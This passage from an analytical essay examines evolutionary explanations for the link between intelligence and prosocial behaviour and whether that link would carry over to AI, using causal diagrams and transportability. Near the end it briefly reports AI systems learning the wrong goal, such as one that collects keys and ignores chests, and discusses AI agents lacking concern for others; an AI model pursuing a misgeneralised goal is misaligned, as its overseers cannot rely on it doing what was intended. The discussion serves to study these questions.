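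Teaching also connects intelligence with helping. Tomasello and colleagues mention that Ache hunters in Paraguay repair their partners' weapons, clear trails for them and show them the best techniques. A hunter who will need his partner again benefits from making him more skilled, but to teach him well, he has to work out what his partner doesn't yet know.

### A simulation of evolving brains

McNally and colleagues tested whether cooperation could favour intelligence by simulating populations of 50 individuals, each controlled by a small artificial neural network. Before each round, the network received its own and its opponent's payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. It could have up to ten units for processing this information and ten more for storing memories. The researchers measured intelligence by the number of these units. A network with none either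 always cooperated or always defected.

In each generation, every individual played a repeated game against every other. Those with higher payoffs, after a deduction for brain size, left more offspring. Random mutations added or removed brain units and changed how the units worked. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, with 50,000 generations per run.

The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, which is named after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each driver would prefer that the other dig, but digging alone is still better than staying stuck.

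| Result of a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects, opponent cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player cooperates, opponent defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

Strategies similar to tit for tat evolved without the researchers programming them in. Selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was rising above the level players would reach in a single game. Individuals with larger brains had an advantage then because they could direct cooperation towards those who returned it. Once most individuals were cooperating, simple networks that always cooperated could spread, and defectors could easily exploit them. Cooperation then fell and the cycle started again.

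Intelligence also favoured more intelligence, because complicated strategies gave an advantage to other complicated strategies that could outwit them. Some networks became false cooperators, which cooperated at first and then defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with greater average intelligence tended to cooperate less (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was positive but negligible (0.009). Greater intelligence did make extreme levels of cooperation more common, including very high ones.

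The simulation supports the idea that cooperative life favours intelligence, but gives little support to the idea that intelligence makes populations kinder. It leaves out some of the pressures most likely to favour kindness. The networks could not leave a bad partner, and they gained nothing from keeping a good one alive.

### From relatives to unrelated allies

dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, ask how cooperation could survive as groups of relatives gave way to groups of mostly unrelated people. In their model, each individual inherits two traits. One is the probability of contributing to a public good, at a cost c, and the other is the probability of developing better cognition, at a cost d. A basic contribution is worth b, and the whole group of n members shares it equally. Before better cognition evolves, selection favours contributing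 when

(b/n) × [1 + (n − 1)R] > c.

This is Hamilton's rule for a group. The 1 represents the share that returns to the contributor. The other n − 1 members get the rest, and R is the contributor's average relatedness to them.

dos Santos and West illustrate the model with groups of 15 and a cost of 0.1. If a contribution is worth 0.6, each member's share is 0.04, so contributing does not pay for the contributor alone. Selection favours it only if average relatedness is above about 0.11, slightly less than that of first cousins.

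Now suppose that cooperation has spread, and that better cognition takes 0.05 from each individual who has it but adds 2.5 to the value of a contribution, perhaps because hunters can predict where their prey will run. Better cognition spreads too, and each member's share of a contribution rises to 3.1/15, or about 0.21. This is more than a member gives up by contributing, so cooperation continues even if group members are no longer related. Cooperation would never have begun if they had been unrelated from the start.

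Simulations confirmed that cooperation and cognition could both survive a sharp fall in relatedness if cognition made cooperation productive enough. Both traits were more stable if intelligent cooperators achieved more together than the sum of their individual contributions. Without this synergy, cooperation in the example above would still collapse among unrelated people once the group reached 31 members, because each person's share of the benefit would no longer exceed what they gave up to cooperate.

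Dos Santos and West think that dependence on one another for survival, like kinship, could have started the process. According to *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015), the ability to collaborate is more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups and become useful for other purposes later. Dos Santos and West suggest that cooperation that arose this way might not last if conflict became rarer.

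In their own model, cooperation makes intelligence more valuable, and intelligence then makes cooperation more valuable. This feedback is more complicated than a common cause producing both traits, but it is not a direct effect of intelligence on anyone's motives. The model assumes that the two traits have no genetic correlation, so a more intelligent member of a group is no more likely to contribute than a less intelligent one. It therefore explains a species-level link, in which both traits increase over a lineage's history, but not the individual-level link found among Swedish men. By the end, contributing also benefits the contributor, so the model does not explain why people would help when doing so leaves them worse off.

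### The case for manipulation

The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten used the term Machiavellian intelligence for the idea that group life favoured intelligence because intelligence helped individuals manipulate and deceive one another. The more members of a group cooperate, the more there is to steal, and a clever thief can profit from a group hunt without making it more successful. Knowing what others believe and want is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them.

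dos Santos and West tested this by letting more intelligent individuals take more than their share. In their formula, an individual's share is multiplied by

(1 + gy)/(1 + gȳ),

where y is the individual's own level of cognition, ȳ the group's average and g the scope for exploitation. If g is 1, an intelligent individual among 14 unintelligent ones takes almost twice an equal share. With the same costs and group size as before, intelligence that adds nothing to the common good can spread among unrelated people once they contribute about 9 per cent of the time. Intelligence that makes contributions more valuable, but does not help anyone cheat, can spread among them only once they contribute about 30 per cent of the time.

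Once exploiters are common, they victimize anyone less intelligent, so even honest people need intelligence to protect themselves. Selection therefore keeps intelligence high even if the group gains nothing from it. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* counts such arms races as a form of runaway selection, alongside the feedback Nesse describes between a trait and others' preference for it. Both could make people more intelligent, but only the feedback clearly makes them more generous.

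Relatedness and partner choice both limit manipulation. In the model, relatedness makes purely exploitative intelligence less likely to evolve, because an individual who cheats relatives harms copies of their own genes. On partner choice, Tomasello and colleagues even claim that a reputation for collaborating well is impossible to fake in front of actual partners. This is plausible for two people hunting together, since each would soon notice if the other never carried anything. It is less plausible in a large group, where people often have to rely on gossip and a skilled manipulator might be a popular partner for years.

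Interdependence therefore favours intelligence whether people use it to help or to cheat, but it favours kindness only if people lose something when their partners suffer, or if cheats are likely enough to be caught.

### What selection left behind

A father who gets up at night to comfort his baby does so out of love, or distress at the crying, and is probably not thinking about his genes. Selection favoured this behaviour because helping one's children spreads one's genes. Biologists distinguish a trait's function, the effect that made it spread, from the psychological mechanism that produces the behaviour in a living person.

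Empathy and affection are two such mechanisms. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that these feelings track how closely another person's success is tied to one's own. They also mention identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, which can be so strong that some combatants feel more fused with their comrades than with their families.

To explain guilt, Tomasello and colleagues imagine someone who takes honey that others need. He enjoys the honey but feels guilty, which makes him less likely to do it again. If the others catch him, his visible guilt also shows them that he accepts the rule, and they may forgive him. A wish for approval can have similar effects, because it makes people care about their reputation even when they are not thinking about its benefits.

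These mechanisms can produce behaviour that no longer serves their function. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that leaders can exploit them by calling followers "brothers" or putting them through extreme rituals, so that some sacrifice themselves for people on whom their evolutionary success does not depend. Kanazawa and Fontaine explain cooperation in anonymous games by the same kind of error. Such kindness can be sincere, even though it evolved because it benefited the genes of those who showed it.

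Selection could also have produced a more calculating mechanism. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) found that selection favours one of two types of agent. One always defects without deliberating. The other cooperates by intuition but, when it deliberates, defects if that benefits it more. Deliberation can therefore only make the second type less cooperative. In populations where agents interact with only a few neighbours, selection favoured intuitive cooperation more strongly and deliberation less.

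The effect of greater intelligence depends on the mechanism. Someone who helps because she wants approval may help less as she gets better at judging when nobody will notice if she doesn't. But if she helps because she can't bear to see others suffer, being unobserved gives her no reason to stop, and greater intelligence may show her better ways to help.

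## Does the evidence favour a common cause?

The evidence supports only part of premise 2, which holds that selection among kin and allies who depended on one another favoured both intelligence and prosocial behaviour. Among primates, depending on others seems to favour helping, but it is much less clear whether it also made brains larger. Among living people, researchers have not yet separated the effect of an inherited common cause from a direct effect of intelligence on prosocial behaviour.

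### Species and individuals

Premise 2 could mean that intelligence and prosociality rise together across species or over a lineage's history (the species-level link), or that the more intelligent members of a species tend to be more prosocial (the individual-level link). Humans may be both more intelligent and more helpful than their ancestors of two million years ago, but it doesn't follow that the most intelligent people alive are the most helpful.

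Suppose selection raised both traits in a population through different genes. After many generations, the average person would be cleverer and kinder. But each child would inherit the two sets of genes more or less independently, so knowing how intelligent someone is would not help predict how kind they are. The model by dos Santos and West assumes that the traits are inherited in this way.

Intelligence and prosociality can also be linked across individuals in a species where selection never favoured the two together. If a childhood illness damages both learning and self-control, for example, children who escape it will tend to do better at both.

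The Swedish records are about differences between individuals, while the evolutionary explanations are mostly about the species as a whole. Explaining the Swedish records by our ancestors' life among allies therefore requires evidence at both levels and a reason to think the same cause operates at both.

### Which primates help?

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. They put food on a board outside the animals' cage. An animal could bring the board within reach by pulling a handle, but it couldn't reach the food while holding the handle, and the board slid away as soon as it let go. Pulling could therefore feed only the others. The researchers ruled out pulling from curiosity or play by also running sessions with no food on the board and counting only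 animals that pulled more when food was there.

The groups differed widely. In one late session, a family of lion tamarins (small South American monkeys) delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials, while a group of lion-tailed macaques delivered none in the last two sessions.

Burkart and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of these differences, including brain size, tolerance at meals, hunting together and strong bonds between males. The amount of care infants received from individuals other than their mothers was by far the best predictor. Species with larger brains helped slightly less, but brain size made no significant difference once the analysis took infant care into account. The children, from three kindergarten groups in Zurich, helped about as much as the amount of shared child care among humans would predict, so intelligence was not needed as an extra explanation for human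 helpfulness.

This is evidence against a direct effect at the species level. If intelligence itself made primates helpful, chimpanzees should have been more helpful than tamarins. The evidence also supports half of premise 2, since animals that raise their young together depend on one another.

However, the test measured only spontaneous helping, and other great apes sometimes help a companion who shows signs of need. Brain size is also only a rough measure of intelligence. The sample is small too. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species had only one group each, and one group may not be typical of its species. Groups of the same species can differ, as Burkart (2015) found in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, a study of 49 common marmosets in which groups with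 more female helpers were less prosocial.

### What made brains larger?

If dependence on allies also produced human intelligence, one might expect primates with more complex social lives to have larger brains. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) tested this on more than 140 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf eaters (KPBS, 2017). In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien gives two possible reasons. Getting fruit may take more thought, because it is available only in certain places at certain times and often has a protective skin. Fruit also provides more energy to run a large brain.

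The study left out humans. Later work has partly revived the social explanation. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used a method that allows for species adapting gradually to a new way of life, rather than at once as in the usual methods. Across 128 species, brains became relatively larger in lineages with more complex social lives and relatively smaller in lineages that turned to eating leaves. The best model explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

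The answer also depends on how researchers measure brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that sociality and cooperation were consistently associated with absolute brain size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size.

Even a firm link with sociality would not be enough for premise 2, because Machiavellian intelligence would produce one too.

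### A model of the human brain

Comparisons between living species can't show what happened in the one lineage that led to humans. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to reconstruct that history with a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills for obtaining food, but it takes a lot of energy to maintain. She uses these skills on four kinds of challenge. The researchers searched for the mixture of challenges that would lead to human-sized brains and bodies.

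| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit for modern humans | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between groups | Two people outsmarting two others | 10% | Usually smaller |
| Competition between individuals | Outsmarting one other person | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays |

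Cooperation shrinks brains in this model because partners can rely on each other's skills. If one woman knows where to dig for roots, her companion doesn't have to learn it too. Competition between individuals can make brains larger, but it doesn't also produce human-sized bodies, because clever rivals leave everyone with less energy to grow. Human-sized brains also evolved only if skilled individuals kept benefiting from further learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible by giving people more to learn from others.

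If the model is right, living among allies did not drive the growth of the human brain, but cooperation might still have shaped what the brain was good at. González-Forero and Gardner note that a life with this much cooperation (30 per cent against nature and 10 per cent against other groups) could have turned human thinking towards cooperating.

But the model leaves out partner choice. In the model, a woman who learns nothing about roots still has a partner to rely on. If her companions could choose their partners, they might leave her to dig alone.

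In a follow-up, González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that brains could grow without any direct selection for larger ones. In this version selection acts only on fertility, which the model measures by the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain size changes according to

change in brain size = ι × Σ L_j S_j,

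where S_j is the strength of selection on the number of follicles at age j, L_j is how closely brain size varies with that number, and ι is the supply of new mutations. If every L_j were zero, the brain would not evolve at all. A challenging environment, possibly with help from culture, makes L_j positive at later ages, so selection for fertility enlarges the brain as a by-product. Adult brains in the simulation grow from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

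This result is striking, but it rests partly on the model's assumption that survival is constant, so a clever individual can't gain by escaping a predator that would have eaten a duller one. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) also reports mismatches with the fossils, such as Neanderthal brains reaching their full size too early. Because the researchers chose the shares of the four challenges to fit adult brain and body sizes, the good fit to those sizes is not independent evidence for the shares. There is little data on how human ancestors actually divided their time.

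### One cause or two?

These results suggest that human helpfulness came mainly from shared child care and human intelligence mainly from the difficulty of finding food. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues instead that shared care led to a series of changes, including both larger brains and more cooperation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give this some support, since human-sized brains evolve in their model only if the young receive a lot of care. But *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* objects that care from helpers isn't associated with larger brains among other primates. Marmosets and tamarins, which share the care of their young, have more offspring than other primates but relatively small brains.

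A hard environment might have been an earlier common cause of intelligence and prosociality. Burkart and colleagues suggest that human ancestors began to share child care after moving into savannah, where the young could not find enough food for themselves. The same habitat may have made finding food harder for adults, which favours larger brains in González-Forero and Gardner's model. If so, the two traits arose by different routes, and only dependence on others led to kindness. This idea is speculative, but it fits the primate tests better than the claim that allies were the main reason for both traits.

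### Genes and twins

One way to look for a common cause at the individual level is to compare genes. A genetic correlation measures how far the genetic variants associated with one trait are also associated with another. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no overlap. In a 2022 analysis of about 85,000 people, Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of about −0.4 between intelligence and antisocial behaviour, which includes aggression and rule-breaking. Variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be associated with less antisocial behaviour.

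This could be a common cause, since some variants may affect brain development in ways that matter for both learning and self-control. But a direct effect would produce the same correlation. If a variant makes a boy more intelligent, and he stays out of trouble because he does well at school, the variant will be associated with both outcomes. Mating can also produce a genetic correlation. If intelligent people tend to have children with kind people, the children inherit both sets of variants, even if no single variant influences both traits.

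Even if the common cause is genetic, it may not be the one in premise 2. Differences between people alive today may come largely from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, and these could impair several abilities at once in any species, however its ancestors lived. Avoiding crime is also different from making sacrifices to help others.

The Swedish twin comparison offers another test. Since Elinder and Erixson pooled identical and fraternal twins, it could not exclude a genetic cause, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that genes alone produced the link. Identical twins would then show no link within pairs, but fraternal twins would, because they differ in about half of the relevant genetic variation. The share of the original link that remained in the pooled sample would be

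½f / [f(1 − r_F) + (1 − f)(1 − r_I)],

where f is the proportion of pairs who are fraternal, and r_F and r_I are the correlations between the twins' ability scores in fraternal and identical pairs. If half the pairs are fraternal and the correlations are 0.5 and 0.8, the share is 0.25/0.35, or about 71 per cent. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from the Swedish data. In the working paper, about 62 per cent of the link with giving remained, and 37 per cent of the link with voting. A purely genetic cause could therefore account for everything that remained, with no direct effect of intelligence.

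Even if the link were just as strong within pairs of identical twins, an illness or injury might have lowered one twin's ability and made that twin less helpful. Comparing twins also cannot show what selection favoured in their distant ancestors.

### Can reasoning widen concern?

The philosopher Peter Singer gives the best-known argument for a direct effect in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepts that altruism began with selection for helping relatives and returning favours, but thinks reasoning has since taken it further. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who wants the biggest share of the meat won't persuade the others by saying that he would benefit. He might say that he did the most work, but then he has to accept the same reason when somebody else did the most.

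Singer argues that this habit leads people to see that, from an impartial point of view, their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on can't know in advance how far it will take them. Once people accept that suffering matters whoever suffers, they have trouble explaining why it shouldn't matter outside their tribe, nation or species.

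Someone can follow this argument and remain unmoved, as Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation implies. The hunter has to care what the others think, or at least need their agreement. Singer's account therefore describes how intelligence could extend a concern people already have, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence creates concern. It is still a rival to premise 2 because it makes intelligence one of the causes of prosocial behaviour.

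It also predicts that more intelligent people will show more concern even for those who are not allies and can't repay them, which selection among allies does not obviously predict.

### Outsiders and animals

Prejudice against other groups provides one test. A meta-analysis by Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015) found that people with higher cognitive ability were less prejudiced, with a correlation of −0.19. The correlation between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes was similar, at −0.20. Hodson and Busseri's *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* used two large British samples, totalling 15,874 people, and found that children with lower intelligence expressed more racism as adults. Because they were tested as children, racist attitudes in adulthood cannot have lowered their scores.

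This is the direction Singer's account predicts, but a correlation of −0.19 means ability accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Hodson and Busseri attribute most of the effect in Britain to socially conservative ideology, which is different from failing to follow an argument for impartiality. More intelligent people may also have a better idea of which answers a researcher will disapprove of. They may have other prejudices, too. Someone who despises religious fundamentalists would look tolerant on a questionnaire about immigrants. And thinking well of outsiders requires little sacrifice, so low prejudice is weaker evidence of a prosocial disposition than giving something up for their benefit would be.

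Vegetarianism involves more of a sacrifice, and the animals can't reciprocate. In a 2007 study in the *BMJ*, Catharine Gale and colleagues followed 8,170 British people who had taken intelligence tests at the age of 10. Of these, 4.5 per cent described themselves as vegetarian by the age of 30. The odds of being vegetarian were 1.38 times as high for each additional standard deviation of childhood intelligence, or 1.20 times as high after the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications. The unadjusted figure would raise a 4.5 per cent chance of being vegetarian to about 6 per cent.

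These results are hard to explain as strategic cooperation with the animals, since animals can't offer people anything in return for not being eaten. But people also give up meat for their health or because their friends have, and about a third of the vegetarians in the study said they ate fish or chicken. The great majority of highly intelligent participants still ate meat, so if reasoning does lead people to care about animals, it had only a limited effect on most of them.

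Comparing individuals may also underestimate the effect of reasoning, because once some people have worked out an argument, others can learn its conclusion without repeating the work. People of every level of intelligence now reject slavery, which many clever people once defended. On Singer's account, the link between intelligence and prosociality in individuals might therefore be strongest while a moral argument is new, and weaken as its conclusion becomes widely accepted.

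### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: selection among kin and allies | Intelligence and helping rise together in species whose members depend on one another | Primates that share infant care help more | Marmosets and tamarins help readily but have small brains; in González-Forero and Gardner's model, cooperation shrinks brains |
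| Direct effect | More intelligent species and people help more, even when the beneficiaries are outsiders | Intelligent people are less prejudiced and more often vegetarian | Larger-brained primates do not help more; games played once give mixed results |
| Strategic cooperation | Intelligent people cooperate more only while it pays | In repeated games, their advantage disappears when cooperation pays less | Giving to charity and vegetarianism bring little return from those who benefit |

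The explanations can be combined. Selection could have given people concern for relatives and allies, and reasoning could then have extended that concern to some outsiders, while much of the cooperation in laboratory games remained strategic. This would also explain why intelligence seems to do so little to prevent psychopathy, since reasoning can't extend a concern that a person lacks.

On this combined view, premise 2 is too strong. It probably overstates how much human intelligence owes to life among allies, and intelligence may have a modest direct effect on how far people's concern reaches. But none of this evidence shows intelligence producing concern in an agent that started with none.

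## When does a correlation carry over to a mind with a different origin?

According to Premise 3, a link due to a common cause extends to a new kind of agent only if the same cause, or a substitute, has also shaped that agent. This is because equally strong correlations can have quite different causes, and the cause determines whether the correlation holds when an agent becomes intelligent in some other way. If intelligence directly makes agents more prosocial, as it may to a modest extent in humans, the link could extend to AI without any shared history, but only if AI has whatever intelligence acts on to produce that effect.

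### Three causes of one correlation

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no arrow means that it doesn't. In the umbrella and wet shoes example, arrows run from rain to umbrellas and from rain to shoes, but not from umbrellas to shoes.

Each arrow can have a number. In *Linear Models*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) defines it as the change in the second variable when the first rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. The variables here are standardised, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. The geneticist Sewall Wright (1934) finds the correlation between two such variables by multiplying the numbers along each route between them and adding the results. A route may be direct or run through a common cause, but it doesn't count if two of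 its arrows meet head to head.

Suppose biologists compare many lineages. Let S be the strength of social selection in a lineage, meaning how much an individual's reproductive success depends on how others treat it. Let I be the lineage's average intelligence and P its average prosociality. The table gives three sets of causes, with invented numbers, each of which would produce a correlation of 0.36 between I and P.

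| Case | Arrows | Correlation of I and P | Change in P if I rises by 1 and S stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause only | S → I (0.6), S → P (0.6) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Direct effect only | I → P (0.36) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Both | S → I (0.4), S → P (0.4), I → P (0.2) | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.2 |

A biologist who discovers a lineage one standard deviation above average in intelligence should make the same guess in all three cases, that its prosociality is 0.36 above average. But suppose a breeder makes a lineage more intelligent by selecting for skill at puzzles, without changing how much the animals depend on one another. If the traits have only a common cause, the animals become no more helpful. If there is only a direct effect, their prosociality rises by the full 0.36. In the mixed case, the equation for prosociality is

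P = 0.4S + 0.2I + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects it. Raising I by one unit adds 0.2, and the other 0.16 of the correlation disappears because S has not changed.

Biologists could tell the cases apart if they could measure S. A common cause makes its two effects independent of each other once its value is known, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020). On days when it rains equally hard, for example, the number of umbrellas no longer helps to predict whose shoes are wet. For standardised variables, the relationship between I and P that remains when S is held fixed is

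(r_IP − r_IS × r_PS) / (1 − r_IS²),

where each r is the correlation between the two variables named. In the mixed case r_PS is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48, so the formula gives (0.36 − 0.4 × 0.48)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.2, which is the direct effect. With only a common cause, it gives 0. Unfortunately, nobody has a good measure of social selection across lineages. If the traits also had another common cause that the biologists overlooked, such as a harsh climate, its contribution would remain in the result and look like a direct effect.

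*Intro to path analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, also lists reciprocal causation, in which each variable affects the other. Dos Santos and West describe this kind of feedback between cooperation and intelligence. It would still matter whether a change in intelligence alone could start that feedback.

### An agent without the history

Building an AI is a bit like breeding animals to solve puzzles, since developers can raise its intelligence without its ancestors having lived among allies. Unlike the bred animals, though, the AI may have had almost no social selection. Suppose, for illustration, that its social selection (S) is two units below average and its intelligence (I) is five units above. Someone who relied on the correlation alone would predict a prosociality of 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is right if there is only a direct effect. If there is only a common cause, the correct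 prediction is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and in the mixed case it is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2.

In the mixed case, more intelligent AI is kinder than less intelligent AI, but an AI needs four units of intelligence to make up for the social selection it lacks. Optimists can therefore correctly expect kindness to rise with intelligence but still overestimate how kind a particular system will be.

### Which mechanisms must be shared?

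Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers may apply a causal finding from one population to another, a property they call transportability. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the results for each age group and reweight them to match New York:

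P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment to x rather than observing who takes it. The asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for younger people and 30 for older people. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are younger, the average benefit there is 16 points. If 40 per cent of New Yorkers are younger, the average benefit in New York is 22 points.

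Now suppose the researchers recorded skill in English instead of age. Skill doesn't influence the treatment, but it tends to increase with age. They find that New Yorkers are more skilled. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the treatment will work differently on them, but if they learn English sooner, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. The data on skill could be the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion" because researchers need to know why the populations differ as well as how much.

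Researchers add a marker to the causal diagram wherever a mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same. If the only marker points to the treatment, because people in one city seek it more often, the treatment's effect carries over unchanged. If every variable has a marker, nothing carries over, and researchers have to study the new population from scratch.

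In the inference from humans to AI, intelligence is the treatment and prosociality is the outcome. If humans and AI differed only in how they became intelligent, the direct effect of intelligence would be the same in both. An optimist like Sumner has to assume something close to this. But humans and AI probably also differ in how they acquire their motives. People get theirs from genes, upbringing and experience, while a language model's behaviour depends on parameters that developers adjust. A second marker therefore points to prosociality, and the human effect can't simply be carried over.

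A correlation that comes only from a common cause is even harder to transfer. It would reappear among AI systems only if social selection, or a substitute for it, varied between systems and affected both their intelligence and their prosociality.

The analysis also assumes that the two populations share a basic causal diagram, which may not hold here. For example, prosocial behaviour involves some sacrifice by the agent, and it isn't clear what a language model gives up when it helps somebody with a tax return.

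### What a direct effect works on

Even a direct effect of intelligence on prosocial behaviour usually involves intermediate steps. In *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams suggests that intelligent people may learn moral norms faster, reason better about morality and understand other people's perspectives more fully. He thinks the Swedish twin comparison strengthens the case for a direct effect, although genes remain a possible explanation.

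Each of these steps relies on something besides intelligence. A woman and a swindler may understand equally well that her elderly neighbour is lonely. She may start visiting him, while the swindler may offer him a fraudulent investment, because only she cares about him. *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the Chinese study of undergraduates, is consistent with this. It found that empathic concern and moral identity helped to account for the link between intelligence and prosociality. These traits involve caring about others or about being good, and an AI might be very intelligent without having either trait.

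The direct effect in the worked example would then depend on K, the agent's existing concern for others. Suppose K is 1 for an ordinary person and each unit of intelligence adds 0.36 × K to prosociality. The effect is 0.36 for ordinary people and 0 for an agent that is indifferent to others. For a sadist with K = −0.5, it is −0.18, because greater intelligence helps him hurt people. Pearl notes that linear models assume every individual responds to a change in the same way, so they may not apply to populations whose members differ profoundly.

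Researchers could then adjust for concern as the treatment example adjusts for age. They could estimate the effect of intelligence at each level of concern among people and reweight the results for AI. But they would need to know how much concern an AI has, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the human evidence. They would also need data on enough people with almost no concern for others. Psychopaths come closest, and intelligence seems to do little to prevent their callousness.

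### Learning the association from text

AI might also acquire the link between intelligence and prosociality by imitating human writing, a route no animal had. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because the statistical patterns of the text contain both.

Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that if engineers created a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, it might inherit the human's motives and keep some of them even after they made it superintelligent. He adds that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. A language model is a much less direct copy, since it learns from what people wrote and not from their brains.

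In a causal diagram, human text would replace social selection as the common cause, with one arrow to the model's ability and another to its prosocial behaviour. This might satisfy premise 3, but human text has the same limitation as social selection. If developers raise ability in another way, such as by rewarding a model for correct computer code, learning from text gives no reason to expect prosociality to rise too.

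A model can also learn the association as a fact about characters. If wise doctors in its training text are usually patient, it will tend to write patient replies when it plays a wise doctor. A more capable model isn't necessarily kinder, since it can also write a more convincing villain. The association a model learns depends on how people portray intelligence, which may differ from how intelligent people behave. Measuring how far models copy the human link requires experiments on the models themselves.

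### Is this a reason for pessimism?

The common-cause argument removes a piece of evidence, so it should return people to what they believed before they considered that evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that advanced AI will be kind, then raises her estimate to 60 per cent after learning that intelligent people tend to be more prosocial. If the common-cause argument fully persuades her, she should go back to 40 per cent, but the argument gives her no reason to go lower.

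If people owe much of their kindness to life among allies, an agent without that history should be less kind than a person unless something else makes up for it. The missing history therefore matters to anyone who started by assuming that AI would be as kind as people are. A less kind agent isn't necessarily hostile, though, just as a calculator has no concern for anyone but does no harm.

Some pessimists rely on a counting argument instead. They reason that a friendly AI is very unlikely because only a small proportion of the enormous number of goals an AI could have are friendly to humans. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post, objects that this proportion means little unless we know the process that picks the goal. It compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle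 whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is one third if the line joins two random points on the circle's edge, one half if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and one quarter if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. The answer depends on what "random" means, and the same may be true of the probability that a random AI is friendly.

One commenter replied that minds with friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds unless somebody builds in very specific information. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author accepts that such counting provides some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the less the counting resembles how developers actually train AI. This seems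 right, and it means that both pessimists and optimists need to explain how training shapes an AI's goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also challenges pessimists by disputing the evidence that AI will pursue catastrophic goals. Researchers have documented systems that learn the wrong goal, such as one that collects keys and ignores the chests they open. The paper replies that many of these systems were very simple and that any current language model could explain the mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still lack the motivation to avoid it, as Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation implies.

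### One lineage and a narrow range

Another objection is that humans are a poor basis for conclusions about minds in general. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had nearly the same structure. If human minds are this similar, a correlation found among people may depend on traits they all share, which no study of people can vary.

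Human ability spans a narrow range, and a correlation found within that range may not hold outside it. A child who grows from 110 centimetres at age 5 to 170 at age 15 has gained 6 centimetres a year, but at that rate she would be 3.2 metres tall at 40. Likewise, a link between intelligence and giving among Swedish men could level off or reverse in an AI far more intelligent than any of them. A narrow range can also hide a strong relationship. Height matters a great deal for becoming a professional basketball player, but it may be a poor guide to which professionals score most, because nearly all of them are tall. The modest human correlation could therefore understate how much intelligence matters over a wider range.

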